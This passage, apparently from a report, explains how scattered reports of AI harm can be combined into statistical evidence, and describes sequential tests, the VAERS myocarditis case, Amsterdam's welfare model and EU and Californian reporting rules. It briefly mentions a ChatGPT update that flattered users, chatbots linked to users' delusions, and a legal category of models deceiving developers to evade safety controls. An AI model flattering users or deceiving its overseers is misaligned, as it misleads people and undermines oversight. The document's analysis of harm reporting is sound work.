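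The same distinction applies to AI. A doctor who finds the wrong dose in an AI scribe's note has just heard the conversation, reads such notes every day and can point to the line, so the report deserves a good deal of trust. A sister who says that her brother stopped sleeping and began to talk about secret messages is probably right too. But she can't tell from one case whether his chatbot caused it, just as a patient can't tell whether a vaccine inflamed his heart. A claimant who believes that a benefits system discriminates against people like him is in a position more like that of Woburn's parents. He may be right, but he has seen too few decisions to know.

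An organisation can limit its questions to what people are good at reporting. Sierra Leone's monitors could report that a neighbour had died without having to diagnose Ebola, and someone with a laboratory could then find the cause.

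## How can scattered reports become statistical evidence?

A doctor who reports a wrong dose gives an investigator one fact to check. Fifty reports about the same AI system are harder to interpret. Without knowing how many people use the system, an investigator can't tell whether it often harms people or is just widely used. Some groups also report much more readily than others.

### What should the count be divided by?

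If reported AI harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be using them twice as much, or people may be reporting more of what goes wrong. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that we cannot tell these explanations apart from a count alone. Several governments are introducing rules on reporting AI incidents, but none has settled what to divide the number of incidents by.

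Santoro describes three possible denominators for a harm rate in health care. A hospital could count every output of its AI, including risk scores that nobody reads. It could count only the decisions in which a clinician responded to an AI recommendation, or it could count every patient visit in which AI played any part. If it records 40 harms in a month with 100,000 outputs, 10,000 such decisions and 4,000 such visits, the rate is 0.04%, 0.4% or 1%, respectively.

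The rate per output is the easiest to lower artificially. If the hospital set its software to recalculate every risk score twice as often, that rate would roughly halve without any change in patients' care. Visits are the easiest to count from existing records, but counting them lumps together cases where AI guided the diagnosis and cases where it did something trivial. Decisions seem the best denominator for harms that begin with a bad recommendation, though most health record systems don't yet mark which decisions involved AI.

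Santoro treats driverless cars as the one field that largely avoids the problem, because companies know how many miles their cars drive. Mileage is enough to calculate a crash rate, but Austin's school district needed to know how often Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus.

### Comparing shares instead of rates

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for finding groups that a system harms more than average, without knowing how many harms occurred or what share of harmed people report. The operator of the reporting database first lists the groups to test, such as every combination of age and sex, and finds out what share of the system's users belongs to each. As reports arrive, the operator flags any group whose share of the reports is more than β (beta) times its share of the users, if chance is an unlikely explanation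 for the difference.

A little algebra shows why this comparison is informative. A group's share of reports divided by its share of users equals its reports per person divided by everyone's reports per person. Reports per person, in turn, are harms per person multiplied by reports per harm. Therefore:

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

*Relative risk* is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. *Relative reporting* is the group's number of reports per harm, including mistaken reports, divided by the average number. If the left side is at least β and relative reporting is at most b, the relative risk is at least β ÷ b.

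The operator can't determine b from the reports and has to assume a value. If b is 1.25, the group sends at most 25% more reports per harm than average, and a flag at β = 1.5 implies a relative risk of at least 1.2. If b could be as high as 1.5, the same flag is compatible with no extra harm.

The method cannot detect a fault that harms everyone equally. If an update doubled the error rate for all users, the number of reports might double, but each group's share would stay the same.

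### Why not run an ordinary significance test after every report?

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the investigator runs it once, at a time fixed in advance. But a group's share of the reports drifts up and down at random, so each additional check is another opportunity for a false alarm. If the investigator checks after every report and stops at the first significant result, the overall chance of a false alarm is higher than 5%.

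Testing repeatedly as data arrive raises the chance of a false alarm. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated tosses of a fair coin and tested for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. The tests wrongly declared the coin biased in 16.5% of the simulations. According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), the chance of a false alarm can reach 100% if the testing never stops.

A widely publicised study seemed to show that "power posing" had benefits, but its lead author later disavowed the conclusion, partly because the team had peeked at the data, as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) recounts. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), outsiders usually need to know how researchers collected the data to detect peeking, because the data alone may look fine. A company or campaign group that announces a significant pattern in its reports should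 therefore also say how often it checked for one.

The operator of a reporting database can't wait for a fixed number of reports before testing for harm, because people may be suffering harm in the meantime. Dai and colleagues offer two kinds of test that remain valid however often the operator checks the data. One, the sequential Z-test, compares the number of reports from a given group with a threshold that rises as reports arrive, so that it stays above the range that chance alone would likely produce.

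The other kind works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets, before each report, that it will come from the group. The odds are fair if the group's share of reports is exactly β times its share of users, and unfavourable if it is lower. A gambler in a fair or unfavourable game has at most a 1 in 100 chance of turning $1 into $100, however long the game lasts. If the gambler reaches $100, the group is probably sending more than its allowed share.

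In the coin simulation, a betting test that could stop at any toss gave false alarms only 3.1% of the time.

### Sixty reports out of two hundred

Suppose a group makes up 12% of a system's users and has sent 60 of the first 200 reports. That is 30% of the reports, or 2.5 times the group's share of users. The operator is testing ten groups with a limit of β = 1.5, and accepts a 10% chance of ever flagging any group wrongly. If this group were exactly at the limit, it would send 18% of the reports, or 36 of the 200 on average.

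The bar in the sequential Z-test is then:

36 + C × √(2.07 × 200 × ln(10 × (2 + log₂ 200)² ÷ 0.1))

The square root comes to about 61.5. The 10 inside it allows for testing ten groups, and the term with log₂ 200 allows for checking after every report. C depends on how much the count can vary by chance. An approximate version of the test uses √(0.18 × 0.82), or 0.384, which puts the bar at about 59.6, so the operator flags the group. The strict version uses 0.5, the largest possible value of C. Its bar is about 66.8, so the operator has to wait for more reports.

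The approximate version reaches its stated error rate only when there are many reports, so an operator should not let it raise an alarm after the first few. An ordinary test planned for exactly 200 reports, with the same allowance for ten groups, would require only 49 for an alarm. The approximate version requires 11 more because the operator checks after every report.

A simple betting test does better here than the strict Z-test. The gambler uses a fixed stake, chosen in advance, so that the money grows by 41% with each report from the group and shrinks by 9% with each report from anyone else. If the group's share of reports is at the 18% limit, the gains and losses cancel out on average. After 60 reports from the group and 140 from others, the $1 has become about $1,650. A flag requires only $100, because a 1 in 100 chance of a false alarm for each of ten groups adds up to the 10% error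 level. The test in Dai and colleagues also adjusts the stake as reports arrive, so nobody has to guess a good one beforehand.

Testing more groups costs less than one might expect. Recall the farm workers who, after a software update, were 1% of an agency's claimants but suffered 10% of its 2,200 wrong decisions a month. Suppose that 6% of people with a wrong decision report it, in every group, and nobody else does. The agency would get about 130 reports a month, 13 of them from farm workers. Even if it tested all 9,920 groups that its files could define, a betting test of this kind would typically flag the farm workers within three months. The monthly audit would have taken about a year. (This works only if the files record who is a farm worker.)

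### Heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination

Dai and colleagues tried their tests on the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), an American database that accepts reports from patients, doctors and vaccine makers. Researchers now know that mRNA COVID-19 vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. The team replayed the myocarditis reports in the order VAERS received them and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex. The table shows when each test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29.

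| Test | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Z-test | 34 reports (22 February 2021) | 70 reports (30 March) |
| Betting test | 61 reports (23 March) | 80 reports (5 April) |
| Strict Z-test | 69 reports (28 March) | 111 reports (20 April) |

On 27 April 2021, five weeks after the betting test's first alarm, Rochelle Walensky, director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), said that federal databases showed no link between COVID vaccines and myocarditis. "We've intentionally looked for the signal," she said, according to *CDC Says It Has Seen No 'Signals' Linking COVID Vaccines and Myocarditis* (2021), a Military.com article. A month later, CDC's *Myocarditis and Pericarditis Following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccination* (2021) noted that reports had increased since April, particularly among adolescents and young adults.

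The real head start might have been shorter. The Military.com article counted 45 VAERS reports of myocarditis by late April, but the replay had 61 by 23 March. The later data may include reports that VAERS had received but not yet published, or the two searches may have used different terms. If officials could see only 45 reports, a test that needed 61 might not have flagged a problem by the time Walensky spoke.

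The team also chose myocarditis with hindsight. VAERS accepts reports of any health problem after vaccination, and officials in early 2021 did not know which one to test. If they had tested 1,000 health problems instead of one, the betting test would have needed roughly 135 reports to flag young men. The replay reached that number in late April, so the warning would have come about a month later but would still have been useful.

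Doctors could have narrowed the search. By April, the American military was tracking 14 cases of heart inflammation (myocarditis) among vaccinated patients in its health system. A spokesman credited physicians who knew that the smallpox vaccine, which the military also uses, carried a similar risk, and who had therefore sent fairly young patients with chest pain for heart tests. Dai and colleagues observe in their later paper on aggregated reporting that the early case studies suggested myocarditis was common after vaccination but missed its concentration in young men, which emerged only when researchers analysed many reports together.

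A more serious weakness is that young men get myocarditis more often even without vaccination. *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US* (Oster, Shay and colleagues, 2022) used insurance claims from before the pandemic to estimate how many cases would occur by coincidence in the week after a dose. The estimates were about 1.5 to 1.8 cases per million doses for men aged 18 to 29 and 0.5 to 1.0 for adults aged 30 to 64. Young men could therefore have sent about twice their share of reports even if the vaccines did not cause myocarditis. A flag at β = 2 was a good reason to investigate, but weak evidence that the vaccines caused the cases.

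Comparing the reports with the number of cases expected gave much stronger evidence. After the second Pfizer dose, VAERS received reports of 52.4 confirmed or probable cases of myocarditis per million doses in men aged 18 to 24, about 30 times the expected number. For boys aged 16 and 17, the figure was 105.9 per million, nearly 80 times the expected number. Of the 1,991 myocarditis reports VAERS received by the end of August 2021, investigators judged that 1,626 met the official case definition. Oster and colleagues thought the true rates were probably higher, because so many of the reports had proved correct and other cases had presumably gone unreported.

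They could calculate these rates because the government had counted the doses (about 354 million). Someone studying chatbots and psychosis has no equivalent count. Psychosis often begins in young adulthood, so young adults could be over-represented among reports about a chatbot even if it had made nobody ill.

### Simulated complaints about mortgages

Dai and colleagues also ran the tests on mortgage data, where they could check the results against a known answer. Journalists at The Markup had found large racial disparities in American loan approvals in 2019, even after allowing for applicants' finances. The researchers used about 183,000 applications that three large lenders had refused. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income, although lenders may have had other reasons for refusing some of these people.

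The team simulated the reports because nobody had sent any. In the first version, applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to report a refusal. In the second, every refused applicant reported. In the third, applicants with the weakest finances reported most, so many of the reports did not describe a harm by the team's definition. The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

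| Who reported most | Reports before first flag, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first flag, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The betting test found groups that did fare worse, even when most reports came from the wrong people. But it raised the alarm soonest when the reports were least reliable, so a fast alarm is not necessarily a strong one. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by 11 to 26. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and then retesting at higher values to see how severe the problem is. Retesting in this way does not invalidate the results.

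The approximate Z-test was faster but could flag groups with hardly any extra harm. At β = 1.6, when applicants with weak finances reported most, it needed only 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05. Some groups in that simulation sent up to 2.7 times the average number of reports per harm. Since 1.6 ÷ 2.7 is about 0.6, which is below 1, a flag did not guarantee that a group faced extra harm.

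### Estimating what people don't report

The conclusion depends on b, so investigators need evidence about how readily different groups report. The simplest approach is to compare reports with a complete record of the harm. *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection* did this with health records from Valencia, Spain, and found that only 27.5% of post-vaccination cases of this nerve disorder had been reported to the region's reporting scheme.

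Usually there is no complete record of incidents to compare reports against. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) gives a way to estimate reporting rates without one, for problems that several people can see, such as fallen trees in New York. If a neighbourhood reports few fallen trees, the city can't tell whether few trees fell or few people called. But once one person has called about a tree, the city knows it is there, and can use the number of further calls before an inspector arrives to estimate how readily people in that neighbourhood report.

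Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 reported fallen trees, and an inspector reaches each one ten days after the first call, which makes 1,000 tree-days in each place. Residents of the first neighbourhood make 200 further calls about these trees, or 0.2 per tree-day, so a fallen tree there goes unreported for an average of five days. Residents of the second make 50 further calls, or 0.05 per tree-day, so the average is 20 days. If residents clear away every unreported tree after ten days, the city will never hear about 14% of the fallen trees in the first neighbourhood and 61% in the second. The second neighbourhood therefore had more than twice as many fallen trees as the first, although the city recorded 100 in each.

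Liu and colleagues used requests about street trees from 2017 to 2020 to estimate that a typical hazard was first reported after 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Residents of some neighbourhoods reported about three times as quickly as others, even for similar problems. Reports tended to come faster from areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents. A city that sent inspectors wherever it received the most calls would therefore neglect some places that needed them.

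When Tropical Storm Isaias struck New York on 4 August 2020, the researchers knew roughly when the trees had fallen, so they could check their estimates against the real delays. The two matched closely when averaged over groups of similar incidents (a correlation of 0.88), but only loosely for individual incidents (0.20). The method can therefore show that a neighbourhood under-reports, but it gives little information about how long a particular tree has been lying there.

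Duplicate reports could help in the same way when several people independently see the same AI failure, such as a driverless car blocking a junction. They help little with a wrongly refused benefit claim, which usually has only one witness. The method also works less well if the witnesses talk to one another, because their reports are then not independent.

### How the methods fail

One person who sends many reports, like the doctor who sent 151 comments about an AI scribe, can invalidate a test that treats every report as independent. Suppose one person had sent 25 of the group's 60 reports in the worked example. If the operator counts that person only once, the group has 36 of 176 reports, and the gambler ends up with 43 cents instead of $1,650. One person could also trigger a flag alone by sending the first 14 reports. A reporting system therefore needs some way to recognise repeat reporters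 without exposing who they are. Liu and colleagues used anonymised caller details to remove repeat calls.

Removing repeat reports does not correct for an organised campaign, because its reports come from different people. Some campaigns send false reports, which an operator can detect by checking a random sample. Others encourage people with real grievances to come forward, as NotMyDebt did in Australia. Deleting these people's reports would be a mistake, but the number of reports can now rise without any rise in harm. If a charity's help led farm workers to send twice as many reports per harm as the average claimant, a flag at β = 1.5 would imply only that their relative risk was at least 0.75. The operator could raise β to 3 for that group, or ask people how they heard about the reporting form and analyse the charity's clients separately.

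Publicity has a similar effect without anyone organising it. The Valencia study cites research in which the share of Guillain-Barré cases reported ranged from 12% to 64%, depending on the vaccine, and suggests that people reported more about vaccines that had caused public alarm. In the myocarditis replay, the betting test flagged young men in March, so the news coverage of late April can't explain that result. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 only on 8 May, when doctors who had read the news would have been more likely to check a teenage boy's heart and report what they found.

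The operator may also be wrong about who uses the system. If the group in the worked example made up 18% of users instead of 12%, the approximate test would require about 81 reports, and 60 would not be unusual. Even for vaccines, Dai and colleagues had to estimate these shares. Their government data gave vaccinations by age and by sex but not by both, so they assumed that men's share was the same at every age. They could not test racial groups because the VAERS data lacked the necessary information. An AI company may know even less about its users, and the mix can change when a new group of customers arrives.

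Harm to very small groups takes the longest to detect. If a group made up 1.2% of users instead of 12%, but had the same 2.5-fold excess of reports, an operator using the same simple betting rule would typically need about 1,430 reports to flag it, instead of about 124. At 50 reports a month, that would take more than two years instead of two and a half months. The smaller group would need to file only slightly more reports itself, about 43 compared with 37, but they would arrive a tenth as often. An investigator who already suspects that a system is harming a small group would do better to check a sample of that group's cases.

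## Which channels bring such reports into AI incident detection?

Someone must collect farm workers' reports in one place before statistical tests can reveal that these workers fare badly. A person harmed by an AI system might write to its developer, the organisation using it, a regulator or a journalist, but most people write to nobody. These channels differ in who may report, who receives the report, whether anyone combines it with others, and what happens next.

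### Who runs the channel?

In their framework for aggregated individual reporting, Dai and colleagues distinguish channels run by a system's developer, by an organisation that uses the system, and by an outsider such as a regulator or charity. A developer knows when it changed the software and can repair faults, but it can also ignore what it learns. An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital that buys an AI scribe, can't rewrite the software, but it can warn its doctors and complain to the seller. An outsider can't repair anything and usually sees only what people send in, though it can go to the newspapers or to court.

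| Channel | Who may report | Who receives reports | How they are combined | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on Hyperscribe | Clinicians who use it | The developer | Each comment gets its own investigation | Sometimes a repair |
| Comments on a hospital system's AI scribe | Doctors who use it | The hospital system | Researchers group them by topic | No fixed response |
| Complaints about American banks | Customers | A federal regulator | Mostly not at all | The bank must respond |
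| VAERS (vaccines) | Patients, doctors, vaccine makers | Federal health agencies | Agencies look for unusually frequent reactions | Agencies investigate the pattern |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | The database's editors | Editors file them as separate incidents | No fixed response |

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates banks, forwards each complaint to the bank, so a customer may get her money back. But Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from analysing the complaints together, although academics who did so found worrying trends. Robodebt's officials treated complaints in much the same way. VAERS, by contrast, can show that a vaccine is causing harm, but a patient who reports a reaction gets little personal benefit.

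Gailmard and colleagues (2025) studied reporting systems in public health and transport to see what AI regulators could learn from them. One lesson from aviation is to separate reporting from punishment. American pilots report near misses to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator, which disciplines pilots. These systems are hard to copy for AI partly because a chatbot may change overnight, while a vaccine stays the same from one dose to the next. A report about a chatbot is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version the person used.

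### Databases built from the news

Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, but most entries concern events that journalists have covered. The OECD's monitor collects AI incidents automatically from news headlines around the world. The MIT AI Risk Repository labels incidents from the AI Incident Database. Because all three rely largely on news coverage, a trend that appears in all of them is much weaker evidence than the same trend in three independent sources.

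Journalists prefer harms that are dramatic and easy to explain. A lawyer who cites invented court cases makes a good story, but a benefits office that misreads back pay probably doesn't, however many families it affects. If reporters tire of a type of failure, its count in the databases will fall even if it is as common as ever. The databases are better as a source of precedents than as a measure of how often failures happen. A hospital buying a sepsis alert can look up how similar products have failed and check for the same faults, and one well-documented case is enough for that purpose.

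Social media can also roughly combine reports. OpenAI quickly withdrew the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, and Dai and colleagues suggest this was partly because likes and reposts on Twitter gave a crude count of the people affected. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives with delusions, but their posts drew no comparably quick response. Dai and colleagues speculate that a company can treat the individual stories in Reddit threads and magazine features as exceptions. They also offer the simpler explanation that OpenAI could easily undo an update but had no such remedy for delusions that had developed over weeks.

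A developer can look for problems without waiting for reports. Anthropic's Clio groups similar conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and labels each group. Clio includes conversations from the many users who leave without complaining, but a conversation doesn't show what happened to the user afterwards.

### Flaw hunters and ordinary users

*Flaw disclosure* is an older practice from computer security in which a researcher who finds a weakness tells the company privately so that it can fix it. Some companies pay a reward, known as a bug bounty. Longpre and colleagues (2025) want AI companies to accept such reports about a much wider range of faults. They supply a sample form and call for legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith.

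Flaw disclosure works best when an engineer can reproduce the fault. If a certain question makes a chatbot explain how to prepare a poison, the engineer can type the question and check the answer. A claimant whose benefit was wrongly reduced can report only her own case. An engineer who reruns it will confirm one mistake but won't learn whether the system makes it often. Dai and colleagues add that companies usually resolve flaw reports one at a time instead of combining them.

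Ordinary users sometimes run their own tests. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favor white faces over Black ones, and they posted many tests of it. The company's study later found a smaller bias in the same direction, and it stopped cropping photos this way. Shen and colleagues (2021) called this *everyday algorithm auditing*. They argued that users notice problems because of their cultural background and their knowledge of the setting in which they use a product, and that public discussion lets other people check the first claim. But they studied cases that had already become famous, so their work can't show how many such efforts went unnoticed.

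These audits can leave a company with many screenshots but no clear fault to fix. A later system, WeAudit, tries to solve this by helping users compare an AI's outputs, discuss them together and write up their findings in a form developers can act on.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, collected data from users more systematically. In 2020 and 2021, its browser extension RegretsReporter let YouTube viewers flag videos they wished they had not seen. According to Dai and colleagues, the study found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible, and that people who didn't speak English were affected most. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

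### How drivers measured Uber's share

Rideshare drivers in Colorado sometimes heard from angry passengers how much a trip had cost, and could compare this with their own pay. Many suspected that the companies were keeping too much of the fare. Their union had backed a transparency bill in 2023, and some organisers thought the bill failed because the companies' lobbyists could quote internal data while the union had only anecdotes and screenshots.

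*FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers worked with the union to measure the *take rate*, the share of the fare that the company keeps. The researchers first proposed putting a notice in each car asking passengers to scan a code and enter what they had paid. Drivers objected that a passenger might complain about the request, and a complaint could make them lose access to the app and so their job. The researchers switched to Argyle, a service that retrieves a driver's Uber records with the driver's permission. They checked Argyle's figures by taking several rides with one researcher driving and another as the passenger.

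Forty-five drivers shared records of 76,625 rides, going back to 2017. Passengers paid an average of $24.71, of which Uber kept $7.44, or 30%. Uber's share peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 24% in 2024. Before seeing their own figures, drivers guessed that Uber kept 55% of their fares and said that 21% would be fair. The true figure for these drivers was 33%, which was more than they considered fair but much less than they had guessed.

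The 30% average may be too high. Calacci and colleagues left out rides on which Uber's fee was negative, for example because the passenger had a discount. An Uber executive later told Colorado legislators that about 25% of its rides in the state lose money, according to The Sum & Substance's *Legislators again look to boost rideshare safety*. If the researchers had dropped a quarter of all rides, and Uber had lost 10% of the fare on each, the average over all rides would be 20%. The real error is probably smaller, because a ride can lose money after insurance and other costs even when Uber's fee is positive. The study's claim that Uber takes more on airport rides and at busy times is also weakly supported. It is based on the most common take rates, while the averages were close to the overall 30% (29% for airport rides, 31% at busy times).

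Colorado's governor signed a transparency law, SB 24-75, in June 2024. Since February 2025, companies have had to show drivers what the passenger paid and what the driver earned, side by side, after each ride. Dai and colleagues credit FairFare with "direct legislative impact", but their evidence is a 45-minute interview with two union organisers, who said the data had helped them decide what to argue for and had made their case credible. The researchers could not trace any wording in the law to their data. One of the researchers also works part-time for the union, and they acknowledge that the organisers may have been reluctant to criticise a partner.

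The organisers also found that averages worked poorly in campaigns and that extreme examples, such as rides on which Uber had kept 80% or more, worked better. An example picked from 76,625 rides is weak evidence about the typical ride, but Uber could not dismiss it as a driver's mistake because it came from Uber's own records.

From August 2026, the law requires companies to give the state details of a sample of up to one trip in a thousand twice a year, which the state will publish without drivers' names (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). If the sample is random, these data won't depend on volunteers recruited by a union, as FairFare's do. Uber stopped letting Colorado passengers tip before the end of a trip and told the Denver newspaper Westword that it did so because of the law. Another bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1273* (2026), proposed capping the take rate at 20%, close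 to what the drivers had called fair, but The Sum & Substance reported that legislators resisted rules on fares.

### Amsterdam consults its welfare recipients

In Amsterdam, officials asked people on benefits about an AI system before using it. *Smart Check* gave each welfare application a risk score, based on 15 facts such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, to help decide which to investigate. More than half of the city's investigations of applications were finding nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and avoid the bias of earlier Dutch systems. In the worst of those cases, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefit fraud.

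The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organisations, describes how the city presented the plan to its Participation Council in late 2021. The council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022 it called on the city to end the project, arguing that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch Amsterdam, a city research site, records that the council also objected to some of the variables, including year of birth, and to the lack of democratic control. The developers removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

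Their first test, in May 2022, showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city had tested its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

The developers then reweighted the training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants with significant errors in their applications, and more to Western applicants with such errors. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, warned that this did not guarantee fairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

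In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, which caseworkers also reviewed. Accounts of the results conflict. The journalists, who obtained the city's data, report that the model flagged more people than before, was no better than caseworkers at finding errors, and was now biased against Dutch people and women. Openresearch Amsterdam reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

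The disagreement about bias may come from the size of the pilot. Suppose the 1,600 applicants had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 72 of the men and 88 of the women. That is 22% more women, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. One analyst could call this result biased and another inconclusive.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The pilot had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said that recipients had always called the old process discriminatory too.

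Sloane and colleagues warned in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* of "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people to make its plans look legitimate. Amsterdam's record partly supports the charge. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, first asked the council about it only later, and went ahead after the council said no. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only the month it was due to start. But the city also removed variables at the council's request and cancelled the project over its own test results, which it would hardly have done if it had wanted consultation only for show.

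The consultation changed details of the model but probably had less influence on the decision to stop. Groot Wassink's reason matched one of the council's objections, but the council had raised it 20 months earlier, and the pilot's results and the memory of the child care scandal seem to have counted for more. The council correctly expected discrimination, but it singled out age, whereas the bias found concerned nationality and sex and changed direction between the first test and the pilot. Its strongest argument was that the city should not profile thousands of people to catch a few, a value judgement that no pilot could have tested. The city discontinued the Participation Council in 2024.

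### What European law requires of companies

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern *high-risk* systems, which include many of those used for benefits, hiring, credit and policing. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must monitor it and report serious incidents to the developer and the authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. In many cases the organisation must also tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

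Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the developer must report a serious incident to the national regulator within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The regulator then has 7 days to take appropriate measures. A claimant or nurse can't start this process directly, because someone at the developer first has to hear of the harm and accept that the AI system probably contributed to it.

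The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, postponed much of this. Article 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026 as planned, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk were also postponed, so it probably requires few if any reports before December 2027.

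The rules do not apply to a high-risk system already in use when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that installs an AI system next year and does not significantly change its design could therefore have until 2030 before it must look for serious incidents or tell claimants that AI is involved.

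### Where can an individual report?

Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the AI Act can complain to a regulator under Article 85. The regulator must take complaints into account but does not have to rule on each one. Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act they learn of through their work. Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026, and the July amendment did not change their dates.

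The EU's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, takes complaints through the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that this tool covers AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, as with ChatGPT. Complaints about other systems go to national authorities. Insiders can use a separate tool, the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

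California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. Members of the public can also report them through a portal run by Cal OES.

| Route | Who may use it | What it covers | Can the reporter stay anonymous? | What the reporter can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
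| EU complaints tool | Anyone | Breaches of the AI Act by systems under the AI Office | No | A reference number, and notice if the complaint is out of scope |
| EU whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to the developer | Breaches involving those systems or general-purpose models | Yes | A receipt within 7 working days, feedback normally within three months |
| National regulators in the EU | Anyone | Breaches involving other AI systems | Depends on the country | The regulator takes the complaint into account |
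| California portal | Anyone | Critical safety incidents | Reports are confidential | The office may review the report |

The whistleblower tool's time limits come from eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. California's law requires the state office to review developers' reports but makes reviewing the public's reports optional.

Very little of the harm that affected people have noticed would count as a critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three types: death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The National Law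 Review adds a fourth type, in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would not normally fit any of these types.

The portal's questions also suit developers better than relatives. According to the legal text on Counsel Stack, a report must explain why the incident qualifies and state whether it involved a developer's internal use of the model. Johnson (2025) notes in CalMatters that from 2027 the office will publish a report on what it receives, but without naming the models. Readers therefore won't be able to count the incidents for any one system.

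In Europe, the main obstacle is that a complaint must allege a breach of the AI Act. Someone who finds realistic sexual images of herself that an AI system made without her consent may have a clear breach to allege, under a ban that applies from 2 December 2026. A benefits claimant whose payment was miscalculated usually has no such breach to allege, because the duties that might protect her have been postponed. The sister of a man with delusions could use the complaints tool if she thinks his chatbot broke the Act's ban on harmful manipulation. But she can't use it to allege that the model's maker failed to assess its risks, because the tool excludes those duties, and only companies that build products on the model can use the separate channel for them.

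Frontline workers fall into another gap. A nurse who sees a bad sepsis alert works for the hospital, not for the developer, so the whistleblower tool may be closed to her. She could still go to a national regulator, with legal protection, if she knew of a breach, but most of what nurses and social workers notice is poor software rather than illegal software. Some of these people can appeal, sue, or complain to a consumer, medical or data protection authority. Those routes may put one case right, but nobody at the other end has to collect similar cases about the same AI system. (American rules on driverless cars do require such reports, but only for crashes.)

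### An intake that works

An organisation can set up a better channel without waiting for a law. Suppose the benefits office wants to learn about the back-pay error from the first caseworker who sees it.

The office would start by making reports easy to send. Caseworkers could have a button on the screen that shows the draft, and claimants could have a telephone number on the decision letter. The form need only ask what happened, when, in which case, and what should have happened. It should not ask people to prove that AI was responsible or to name the rule that somebody broke. It should accept reports from relatives and have room to describe a series of events as well as a single one, since some harms build up over weeks. The office should store names separately from the reports, as FairFare did with its drivers, because caseworkers may worry about their jobs and claimants about their benefits.

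The reporter should then get a reference number and a date by which to expect an answer. The AI Office's timetable for whistleblowers would be adequate. Under it, they get a receipt within seven working days and learn within 14 whether the report has reached the right place. Some reports need a faster response. If a family is about to lose its rent money, somebody should correct the payment that day and look for the cause afterwards.

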